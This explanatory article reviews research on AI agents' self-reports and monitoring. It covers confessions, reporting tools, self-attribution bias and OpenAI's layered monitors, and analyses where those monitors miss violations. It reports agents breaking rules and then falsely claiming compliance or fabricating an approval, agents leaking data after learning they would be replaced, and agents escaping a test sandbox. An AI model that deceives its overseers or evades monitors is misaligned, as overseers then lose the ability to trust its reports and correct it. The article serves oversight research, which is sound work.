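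The agents were tested in 15 other environments from three existing benchmarks. The tasks included programming, system administration and simulated office work, and the runs were typically about twice as long as in training. The main measure was the share of runs in which the misbehaviour succeeded and went undetected.

| Model | Undetected success before training | After training | Approximate share of successes unreported |
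|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 22% |

The figures before and after training are joint rates, like OpenAI's 4.4%. The last column estimates the conditional miss rate by dividing the figure after training by the figure before. This estimate assumes that nothing detected the misbehaviour before training and that the agents succeeded equally often afterwards, which seems roughly true of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini's joint rate fell from 33% to 14%, so on this estimate it still failed to report about four in ten of its successful attacks after training.

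All three models are older and much less capable than those behind today's leading agents. A more capable agent might recognise its own misbehaviour more reliably, but it might also be better at suppressing the report. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

False alarms were close to zero on harmless runs, a much better result than for hallucination confessions. The difference makes sense because an agent with secret instructions to leak a file has a clear signal that something is wrong, while a model often cannot distinguish a fact it remembered from one it invented.

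Lee and colleagues also compared the tool with a separate monitor, running on GPT-4.1, that read the agent's outputs. Even when set to flag 5% of harmless runs, more than most companies would accept, the monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. The reporting tool did especially well when each action looked innocent, as when an agent consistently booked expensive flights from a favoured airline. The monitor did as well or better when an action was plainly suspicious, such as downloading malware. Because the two methods tended to miss different attacks, an auditor could expect to catch more by using both than by using two monitors of the same kind.

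Neither method alone fully withstood deliberate attempts to defeat it, but the combination held up best.

Training an agent on secret instructions might teach it to report only secret instructions, so the researchers also put the agents in charge of a company's email, where they discovered that an executive planned to replace them. The agents had a general goal but no instruction to misbehave. Some leaked confidential information or took other harmful steps, and training made them more likely to report these actions. The scenario is artificial, but it is closer to the case that worries safety researchers, in which an agent decides on its own to misbehave.

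The reporting tool also had few side effects. Training the model instead to ignore malicious side tasks made it ignore legitimate ones too, and its compliance with harmless system instructions fell from 97% to 4%. An agent with the reporting tool kept following its instructions, good or bad, and the tool only made the bad behaviour visible. The operator still needs another system to stop the action when a report arrives.

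An auditor should not treat the absence of these reports as evidence that the agent followed its whole policy. An agent that misreads a decimal point is not scheming, so it has no reason to call the tool. Even when an agent is scheming, it must be both able and willing to report it. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes ability from willingness and argues that, among models skilled at using tools, a low reporting rate reflects unwillingness. That goes a little too far, since a skilled model may also fail to recognise that it has done anything wrong.

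### A separate reviewer inside the model

Confession training and the reporting tool both change the model that does the work, so either could in principle affect its ordinary behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the reviewer in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that the operator can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers. It then comes on, the software inserts a request for a review, and the model writes an assessment ending in "pass" or "fail". The software removes the review from the conversation before the model continues, so the review cannot influence later answers either.

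The researchers tested the adapter on a copy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, that other researchers had trained to misbehave and then deny it. The model had learned to exploit invented preferences in its reward model, such as one for answers that mention countries' populations. An outsider would see only an odd detail in an otherwise normal answer.

| Reviewer | Bad answers detected | Good answers passed |
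|---|---|---|
| The misbehaving model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The misbehaving model, with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Dietz and colleagues report this as 96% overall accuracy, the average of the two rates in the last row. The adapter missed 3.4% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 4.7% of good ones. Half the test answers were bad. If only 1% were bad, 10,000 answers would produce about 97 correct flags and 465 false ones, so roughly one flag in six would be right.

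The gap between the adapter and ordinary Llama suggests that the adapter uses knowledge inside the misbehaving model. Part of the gap may come from practice at reviewing, because ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. Some of the adapter's reviews also named the invented preferences, although the researchers had left them out of its training data, and this is stronger evidence than the percentages.

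The results are less clear about where the adapter's information comes from. One version read the internal states exactly as the model had produced them, which should have been more faithful, but its overall accuracy was only 85% to 87%. The best version reprocessed the whole conversation with the adapter switched on. The researchers trained each version once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the request, so the 96% may be slightly optimistic.

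The adapter also shares some weaknesses with confessions. It was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training had specifically covered them, perhaps because the model does not represent an invented number as false. It sometimes described a violation accurately but argued that the violation was legitimate and returned a "pass", so an auditor should read the reviews rather than count the verdicts. Direct attacks on the reviewer also succeeded in some tests.

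The adapter appeals to external auditors mainly because someone other than the developer could train it. An auditor with access to the model's weights could build a reviewer, keep its training data private and run it without changing the product. Developers of leading commercial models rarely give outsiders that access.

### Confessions to things that never happened

A detailed confession can be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with hidden traits and found that how often they confessed varied greatly with the trait and the question's wording. A control model with no implanted trait also produced a specific and alarming confession, much of which echoed the question. An interrogator who expected to find a hidden goal could easily have believed it.

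Some models also confess much more readily than others. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Dietz and colleagues used, falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. With only 40 questions for each trait, the true rate behind a measured 20% could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, but the difference between the models is large. A model that confesses less readily may produce fewer false alarms and miss more violations, so a reporting method that works on Llama may need new tests before anyone relies on it in a newer model.

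eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* suggests that confessions could provide an audit trail for external auditors. They would be better used as leads. If the paying agent confesses to a $9,000 payment without approval, the auditor can look for the payment in the bank statement and the approval in the company's records. The auditor should check a random sample of the clean reports in the same way, because a confession that the agent never made leaves nothing to follow up.

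## Whether a model judges its own actions fairly

OpenAI's models write a confession in the same conversation as the answer it reports on, so the conversation shows that the model is judging its own work. Khullar and colleagues tested whether this affects the verdict. They define *self-attribution bias* as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. For example, the paying agent might rate an unapproved $9,000 payment as a serious violation if someone describes it in a new conversation, but as a minor one if the agent has just made it.

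### How the experiments worked

The researchers asked the model to rate its action in the same turn that produced it, in the next turn, or in a fresh context where the user's message contained the action but gave no sign that the model had produced it.

The researchers also varied where the action came from. The model had just generated some of the actions itself (*on-policy*). Others were stored examples from another model or a person (*off-policy*), which the researchers inserted into the conversation as if the model had written them.

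The paper reports on ten models but names eleven, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. In the main coding test, the models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be faulty. In another coding test, they planted comments that encouraged insecure code and kept only the patches in which the model had followed those comments.

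The computer-use tests included 200 stored scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. They also included a simulated company inbox from which the models could leak confidential documents.

### Working and faulty patches

The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

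When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It was 0.89 when GPT-5 rated a patch in the same turn that produced it, and 0.92 in the next turn. This means GPT-5 misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in a fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same turn.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would not change it. It fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones. A developer could correct for a uniform increase by raising the pass mark, but that does not work when the increase is mainly in the ratings of faulty patches.

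The fall is also larger in practice than it looks. Suppose the ratings of working and faulty patches follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the pass mark so that the checker rejects 5% of working patches. The share of faulty patches that pass is then

miss rate = Φ(1.645 − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| AUROC | Miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate |
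|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.89 | 46% |

Real ratings on a ten-point scale do not follow neat bell curves, so these miss rates are only illustrative. Still, an auditor who dismissed a 0.1 fall in AUROC as minor could be badly wrong.

The bias also affected security decisions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection. In the inbox simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Reversals this extreme were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had made them click it.

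### Why stored examples can hide the bias

Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own work. A developer who tested a self-checking agent on stored patches might therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 but get 0.89 in use.

That comparison changes both the judge and the author, so by itself it could just mean that Sonnet 4 is a fairer judge than GPT-5. But the researchers also had the models rate one another's patches, and ratings rose most when a model rated its own. The AUROC figures come from this one pair of models, and 0.99 is very high for judging code by reading it. The effect probably runs in the same direction for other agents, but its size could be quite different.

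The bias sometimes appears even in stored examples. Ratings also shifted in the 200 computer-use scenarios, all of which were stored. On stored essays about ethical dilemmas, the average shift varied by model, from 0.74 points in one direction to 2.42 in the other.

Stored examples may be poor substitutes because models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted statements that contradicted models' usual preferences into the models' side of a conversation. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of these statements, depending on how the researchers inserted them, and never disowned its own. The paper also found that some models were more likely to claim successful coding work as their own than failed work. A model may therefore judge a stored failure as someone else's mistake. *From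 Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also argues that models trained as assistants recognise their own text and react to it.

An auditor should therefore test a self-checking agent on actions it has just taken, and ask for its verdict at the same point in the conversation as in the product. If one in ten attempts to provoke a violation succeeds, a test with 500 violations needs about 5,000 attempts. The auditor also needs an independent way to identify the violations, such as a software project's tests.

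Measuring only the bias takes less work. The auditor can have the model rate each new action twice, once at the point where the product would ask for a rating and once in a fresh context. A consistent difference between the two ratings shows the bias, even if nobody knows the correct rating.

OpenAI tested confessions on the model's own fresh answers, so its results already include any such leniency. Gabriel Wu, who works on confessions, asked in an online discussion of the bias study whether models go easier on themselves than on others in the format that confessions use. He was somewhat surprised to conclude from the code ratings that they do. But the study did not include a model trained to confess, and that training might reduce the bias.

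### Stated authorship and newer models

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and either told them who wrote the patches (themselves or another model) or did not mention the author. A model's average ratings across the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The researchers also found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

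*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models gave higher ratings to work labelled as their own. Ten models, most of them from spring 2026, were asked to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then to rate such selections from 1 to 7. Labelling a selection as the model's own, rather than another model's, raised its average rating by 0.43 points, regardless of its actual source. All ten models showed this effect. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility ratings.

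*Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling this model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript moved their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a shift of 0.2 points would fit easily within the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues regard as small. Story ideas also have no right answer, so a label probably has more room to sway the rating.

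A developer should still leave authorship labels out of a checker's instructions, since removing them takes almost no effort. Even false labels can have an effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gave models false identities and found that their preferences followed the assigned identity.

None of these later tests repeats the main comparison by Khullar and colleagues, in which the conversation itself implies who acted. The models in that comparison are all more than a year old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026. So the newer models' small response to a label is weak evidence about how they judge an action they have just taken. The original tests also covered short, simple tasks, so the effect in a session with hundreds of actions is unknown.

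### Own style and deliberate concealment

Self-attribution bias differs from *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of people or other models. Self-preference can arise because a model favours its own writing style. Style cannot explain self-attribution bias, because the action is identical in both conditions. The two biases may need different remedies, since moving an essay to a fresh context removes any sign of authorship in the conversation but leaves the style intact.

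Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may favour its own work for good reason. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 and two weaker models favoured their own summaries, but a strong model's summaries may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for failing to separate bias from real differences in quality. According to Chae and colleagues, that paper attributes almost 90% of the measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

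In their own experiment without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two models that gave nearly everything similar scores. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference after controlling for how familiar the text was to the judge, and the preference was stronger when the judge recognised its own output. The question remains open, though self-preference seems to have played little part in the coding tests, since Khullar and colleagues found hardly any extra leniency towards a model's own patches in a fresh context.

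Deliberate concealment is an unlikely explanation for the lenient self-assessment here, because a model trying to protect its own violations would have reason to excuse them wherever it recognised them, including in a fresh context. Either way, the checker can end up passing its own violations. An auditor should not treat leniency as proof of scheming, and a developer who has ruled out scheming has not shown that the self-checks work.

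### How far a fresh context or another model helps

Khullar and colleagues recommend asking for the verdict in a fresh context. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse work from the original conversation. The checkers in Claude Code and Codex already make their decisions in separate calls, and Claude Code also hides the agent's prose from its checker.

A fresh context removes the cue that causes the leniency, but it does not give the model knowledge it lacks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 texts (code, tutorials and scripts for talks) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors.

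| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported errors that matched a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Opus 4.6, same conversation, repeated review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh context | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Song found no significant difference between reviewing in a fresh context and reviewing once in the same conversation. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had reported an advantage for fresh contexts based on the first of three runs. The later analysis uses more of the data and leaves out one run of doubtful origin.

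This conflicts with the coding results less than it might seem to. Opus 4.6 inserted the errors in separate sessions, so in the same-conversation reviews it was judging mistakes it had not made in that conversation. Self-attribution bias is often weak or absent under those conditions. Unlike the reviewer in a fresh context, the same-conversation reviewer could also see the original request.

Adding a review by a different model helped more than adding a second one by the same model. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from a different developer, found fewer errors than Opus 4.6. The mixed pair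 still missed 65 errors, and both models probably missed some of those for the same reason.

Song's figures are rough because a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The texts were in Korean, while many of the fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 were in English, so the program may have undercounted what those reviews found.

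A separate judge also helps an auditor compare several agents, because it can hold them all to the same standard. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) asked 12 models to identify where they had inferred more about a user than the evidence supported. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate of this overreach, 13.0%, but an outside judge gave it the highest, 48.7%. Models that reported more overreach tended to receive lower rates from the judge (a rank correlation of −0.60). With so few models, the true correlation could be close to zero, but an operator choosing between two agents should not assume that the one reporting fewer violations commits fewer.

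## What agents report without training to confess

Most agents have not been trained to confess and have no reporting tool. When such an agent stops work, it writes a short message about what it did, and many users read nothing else. Nobody has asked the agent whether it followed the rules, so it may not mention a violation.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared these messages with what the agents had done. The agents worked in seven invented organisations on tasks they could not fully complete without breaking a rule. In one task, the agent has to pay out a research grant, but the payment needs two signatures and has only one. Nobody is available to sign, so an agent that follows the rule has to stop and report that the payment is still pending.

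### How the violations arose

The researchers wrote 97 scenarios and ran twelve open models on them. In one version of each scenario, the user states the rule, and in another it appears only in an internal document that the agent has to read. The researchers also varied persistence. In the persistent runs, they told the agent to see the job through, and their software reminded it to continue up to six times if it stopped early. Each reminder carried a notice that it did not come from the user, so the agent would not mistake it for permission.

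The agents broke rules written in documents in 43.6% of runs with persistence and 32.2% of runs without it. They broke rules stated by the user in only 8.5% of runs with persistence. Code identified the violations by checking the tools' logs and the final state of the server, without using what the agents wrote.

Ignorance of the rules explains few of these violations. In 98.3% of the persistent runs that broke a document rule, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. The researchers examined 98 of these runs more closely, and in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. OpenAI attributed most of its model's unconfessed violations to ambiguous instructions or unnoticed mistakes. That explanation fits less well here, but it still covers some cases, since 37 of the 178 violations in the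 full sample happened when an agent ran a command as a test or by mistake.

### Five kinds of final report

Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the transcripts of those 178 violations and sorted the final reports into five types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of report | How it might read in the grant task | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of compliance | "I paid the grant in line with the procedure." | 60 |
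| Action described, but not as a violation | "I paid the grant using the emergency option." | 49 |
| Violation disclosed with a justification | "I paid without the second signature because the grant was urgent." | 43 |
| Violation disclosed | "I paid without the second signature, which breaks the procedure." | 24 |
| Violation omitted | "I checked the grant file and updated the budget." | 2 |

The agents admitted the violation in 67 reports (38%) and claimed to have complied in about a third. The 49 reports that only describe the action are still useful, because a reader who knows the rule can recognise the violation. An auditor should therefore compare what the agent says it did with the policy, rather than search for an admission.

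Some reports contained false statements. gpt-oss-120b published a status update to thousands of subscribers without the required sign-off, then listed it as a draft still awaiting sign-off. Muse Glimmer 30B, a model from Meta, submitted a regulatory return after recording an approval that the finance chief had never given, and its final report repeated the approval as fact. An auditor would have to check the approval with the finance chief, because a tamper-evident record would not expose an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

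The models differed widely. Google's Gemma 4 26B claimed compliance after 12 of 20 violations and Muse Glimmer 30B after 12 of 19, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in 10 reports and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did so in 5. These samples are too small to give useful rates. By Wilson's formula, 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 39% to 78%. At 95% confidence, Qwen's true rate could be as high as 26% and DeepSeek's as high as 45%. But the difference between Qwen and Gemma is very unlikely to be due to chance. If Qwen made false claims 60% of the time, the probability of seeing none in ten reports would be about 1 in 10,000.

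The sample also includes only tasks on which a model broke the rule under pressure to persist and followed it otherwise, so it leaves out violations that occur regardless of pressure. When Sonnet 5.5 sorted 21 runs twice by type of report, it chose the same type for 18 of them. Even full agreement would have shown only that the judge was consistent, not that its choices were correct.

Models that broke the rules more often also tended to admit it less. The six that broke them most often disclosed 24 of their 119 violations, and the other six disclosed 43 of 59. An operator who compares two agents by counting admissions can therefore mistake the less safe one for the safer one. In 100 persistent runs with rules in documents, Gemma 4 26B would commit about 80 violations and disclose 4, if it admitted one in twenty as in the sample. Qwen 3.8 27B would commit about 7 and disclose 6, admitting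 nine in ten.

Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and did not ask the agents directly whether they had complied. Asking directly might well have produced more admissions, since OpenAI's model was fairly forthcoming when asked to confess, even before its confession training.

### Confidence checked against an exact score

Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, avoided the need for a judge by using the word game Contexto. The game ranks every valid guess by how close its meaning is to that of a hidden word, with the hidden word itself at rank 1. A language model proposed words inside an evolutionary search, a procedure that keeps the best guesses and asks the model for variations on them. With each guess, the model gave its reasons and estimated the chance that the guess would rank in the top 100.

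This is a clean test because the game scores every valid guess immediately, including the bad ones, whereas auditors of ordinary agents usually have only the failures that somebody noticed. The score also comes from a program that never reads the model's explanation, so a persuasive explanation cannot raise it. The model's stated confidence did not affect which guesses survived, so exaggerating did not help in the search. The researchers also ran 25 searches without asking for reports and detected no difference in how the search went.

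The models produced 12,249 reports, and the researchers could score 11,976 of them. The table shows the three models that ran the evolutionary search. AUROC, as in the coding tests, measures how well a model's confidence separates successes from failures.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Overstated by a factor of | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 | 0.655 |
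| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 | 0.717 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 | 0.625 |

The models were overconfident, though the factors are probably too high. The instructions asked about the best of the proposed words, usually three, but the researchers scored the first word the game accepted. If the other two words did no better on average than the first, the best of three would succeed at most three times as often. Success rates would then be at most 30% for Qwen, 37% for Gemma and 22% for Ministral, so the models would still have overstated their chances by factors of at least 1.6, 2.0 and 3.1 respectively. In a simpler version of the game, Qwen proposed one word at a time, so this mismatch could not arise, and its stated chances still exceeded its success rate by about 42 percentage points.

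Of the three models, Gemma was the best at telling good guesses from bad ones, but its stated chances of success were the furthest from its actual success rate. An auditor could still use such a model's confidence to decide which work to check first. To turn a stated 75% into a realistic probability, the auditor would need scored results from the same kind of work.

The search also became better at finding the hidden word without favouring guesses that came with accurate reports. This is limited evidence about training a model only on results, because the search selected words and never changed the model. Pan and colleagues tested three fairly small models on one game. The reports were forecasts rather than accounts of whether the model had obeyed a rule, so even a very inaccurate one could reflect overconfidence rather than concealment.

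### Models predicting their own conduct

An auditor might also ask an agent how it would behave in untested situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined whether such answers describe the model that gives them in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine kinds of behaviour, including lying under pressure, exploiting flaws in a scoring system and breaking company policy.

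In the test of sycophancy, for example, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 that they did not track them at all. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not show in which subjects it gives way most often.

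The researchers also put the same questions to each model about capable AI agents in general.

| What the model was given | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

When the model had only a description, the general question predicted its behaviour better, although a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. When it had the exact questions, the difference between the two was small enough to be chance. The measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's conduct better than either, with a correlation of 0.53, and didn't require asking the model anything.

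If a model had special self-knowledge, its predictions about itself should fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. But predictions made from the exact questions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with the model's own (+0.27). The most likely explanation is that models have learned from their training text how AI assistants tend to behave, and give much the same description when asked about themselves.

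On some of the tests, the models behaved so similarly that there was little self-knowledge to have. On questions of plain ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. But on one of the tests of whether agents follow company policy, about 97% was, and the models still predicted their own behavior poorly. Some of that failure may reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction, since the models saw only the opening of those tasks.

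Asking about "you" clearly made the answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than that of AI agents in general. When they were given the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs to be repeated. The gap is in the same direction as self-attribution bias, but here the models had not yet done anything to excuse.

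More capable models showed no clear improvement. On the four tests suitable for comparing them, the correlation for direct self-reports was 0.02 higher for leading models than for smaller ones, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17.

These results concern agents' general statements about their conduct. An agent is better placed to report a particular action, because the action is in its context. The results are therefore a strong reason to distrust "I never pay without approval", but a much weaker reason to distrust "I paid this invoice without approval".

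### Giving self-reports to an auditing model

A poor self-description might still help someone find failures. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested this in a side experiment in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, a study of how well models predict changes in their own answers. An auditing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to lead other models into unsafe behaviour in 100 scenarios. In one condition, the tested model first described where it might go wrong in the scenario, and the auditing model read this description before planning its approach. The tested model kept no memory of writing it. A separate model, which did not see the description, then scored how badly the tested model had behaved.

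The self-reports helped the auditing model a little, if at all. It tended to draw out somewhat worse behaviour from the Llama and Qwen models when it had their reports, and the difference grew after the researchers trained those models to predict their own behaviour. But most of the differences were within the margin of error, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a clear benefit. The pattern was weaker for the Claude models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the training made behaviour worse even when the auditing model had no self-report, which narrowed the difference between audits with and without reports.

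When open models that had not been trained to confess misbehaved, at least one failure they had predicted occurred in 52% to 56% of scenarios, depending on the model. It is hard to tell whether that is good, because the auditing model usually planned its approach around the self-report and may have produced the predicted failures by looking for them. A generic list of things that go wrong with AI agents might also have matched half the time. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have given the auditing model a different model's report on the same scenario. If that had helped just as much, the useful part would have been the general advice.

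### Proof, admission or lead

Self-reports are weakest as proof of compliance. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its jobs. It claims compliance whenever it has complied, but also after 60% of its violations, as Gemma 4 26B did in the sample. When this agent claims compliance, the chance of a violation falls only from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90), or about 6%. If it made false claims after only 5% of violations, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. The auditor must compare the agent's reports with an independent record to know how often it makes false claims, and the rate may change with the next model.

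An admission deserves more weight, because models tend to err in their own favour and because it usually names an event the auditor can look up. It is not conclusive, since models sometimes confess to things that never happened. *Unfinished-Bench* sorted only reports that followed a real violation, so it cannot show how often false confessions occur in ordinary final reports. Auditors also cannot reliably estimate the number of violations from admissions, as the comparison of Gemma and Qwen shows.

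The evidence best supports using a self-report as a lead, which only has to point to trouble more often than chance. Confidence in the word game met that standard for all three models in the evolutionary search. The form of the question matters too. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour, the correlation was +0.22, compared with +0.04 when they asked for a rate. An auditor would therefore do better to ask the paying agent which of two batches of invoices is more likely to contain a mistake than how often it makes mistakes, though the experiment with the auditing model suggests that the gain may be small.

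A bad lead wastes little more than the time it takes to check, provided that the auditor does not rely only on the agent's leads. With time for 1,000 inspections, the auditor could inspect 299 actions chosen at random and use the other 701 inspections to follow leads. If none of the 299 is a violation, the sample supports an upper limit of 1% on the overall violation rate. Violations found through leads still need correcting, but the auditor cannot use them to estimate that rate, because the agent influenced which actions the auditor inspected.

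## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and the outside review of it

An agent's account of its own work is at best a lead, so OpenAI has other models read what its internal agents do. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described this monitoring in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking read coding sessions after they ended, including the agent's private reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then expanded the monitoring and described the new version on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026).

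The monitors check for *misalignment*, which here means conduct that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving someone, acting without authorisation or manipulating a test. This policy is much vaguer than a $5,000 payment limit, and most checks need judgement.

### Four layers

OpenAI numbers its monitoring layers from 0 to 3. The early layers use little computation to screen a lot of traffic, and the later ones use more computation on fewer cases.

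Layer 0 consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes to produce each word) instead of its text. A probe could in principle detect deception that the agent never put into words. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article from a Spanish-language technology site, the company tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting extra false alarms. It is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag.

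The 5% sample is more useful for measuring how often the probes miss violations than for catching the ones they miss. Suppose 100 sessions contain violations and the probes flag 80 of them. On average, the sample will include one of the remaining 20, with a 36% chance (0.95^20) that it will include none. Over a longer period, each missed violation in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic, so OpenAI can estimate the probes' miss rate. The estimate will be too low if the next layer overlooks the same violations.

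Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and reasoning (which Auto-review does not see), with the context the agent had when it acted. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* adds that internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. The reviewer runs at set points in the agent's work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for these two kinds of traffic.

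If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent takes over in layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up what a test was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one version to look for security incidents that may need someone to step in, and another to look for behaviour that its alignment researchers should study.

In layer 3, which applies to sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person. The agent does not write the network log, so this is like an accountant checking a company's books against its bank statement. The comparison seems to happen only after the earlier layers have flagged a case, so it can confirm or dismiss a suspicion but not raise one. An external auditor could start with unexpected connections in the network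 log and check whether the monitors had flagged the sessions that produced them.

Each layer can also discard a real violation. If three layers in a row each pass on 90% of the violations they receive, about 73% of the violations (0.9³) reach people. These rates are invented and OpenAI's may be much better, but an auditor has to test the whole chain to find out.

### Dependence on the agent's reasoning

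The monitor works best when the agent writes down what it is trying to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) calls this *monitorability* and explains that a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. A new model that writes less of its reasoning could therefore raise the monitor's miss rate even if the monitor hasn't changed. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and an auditor would want those measurements for every monitored model.

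Training can also make a model harder to monitor. If a developer penalised a model whenever the monitor flagged it, the model might learn to avoid flags by keeping its plans out of its reasoning. OpenAI's October account has a section on monitoring without encouraging this. But the flags still influence training indirectly. *How we measure alignment* explains that OpenAI tracks them during a training run and considers them when deciding whether to continue or modify the run. A few such decisions put far less pressure on a model than a penalty on every answer would. Over many runs, though, they could still favour models that attract fewer flags, whatever the reason, which makes a fall in flags ambiguous in the same way as a fall in confessions.

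OpenAI tests the monitors by running them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat them. Simulated attacks, like all planted violations, may be unreliable because an agent may behave differently when it suspects a test. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models, but a rate measured in a test may be too high or too low.

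### The terms of the outside review

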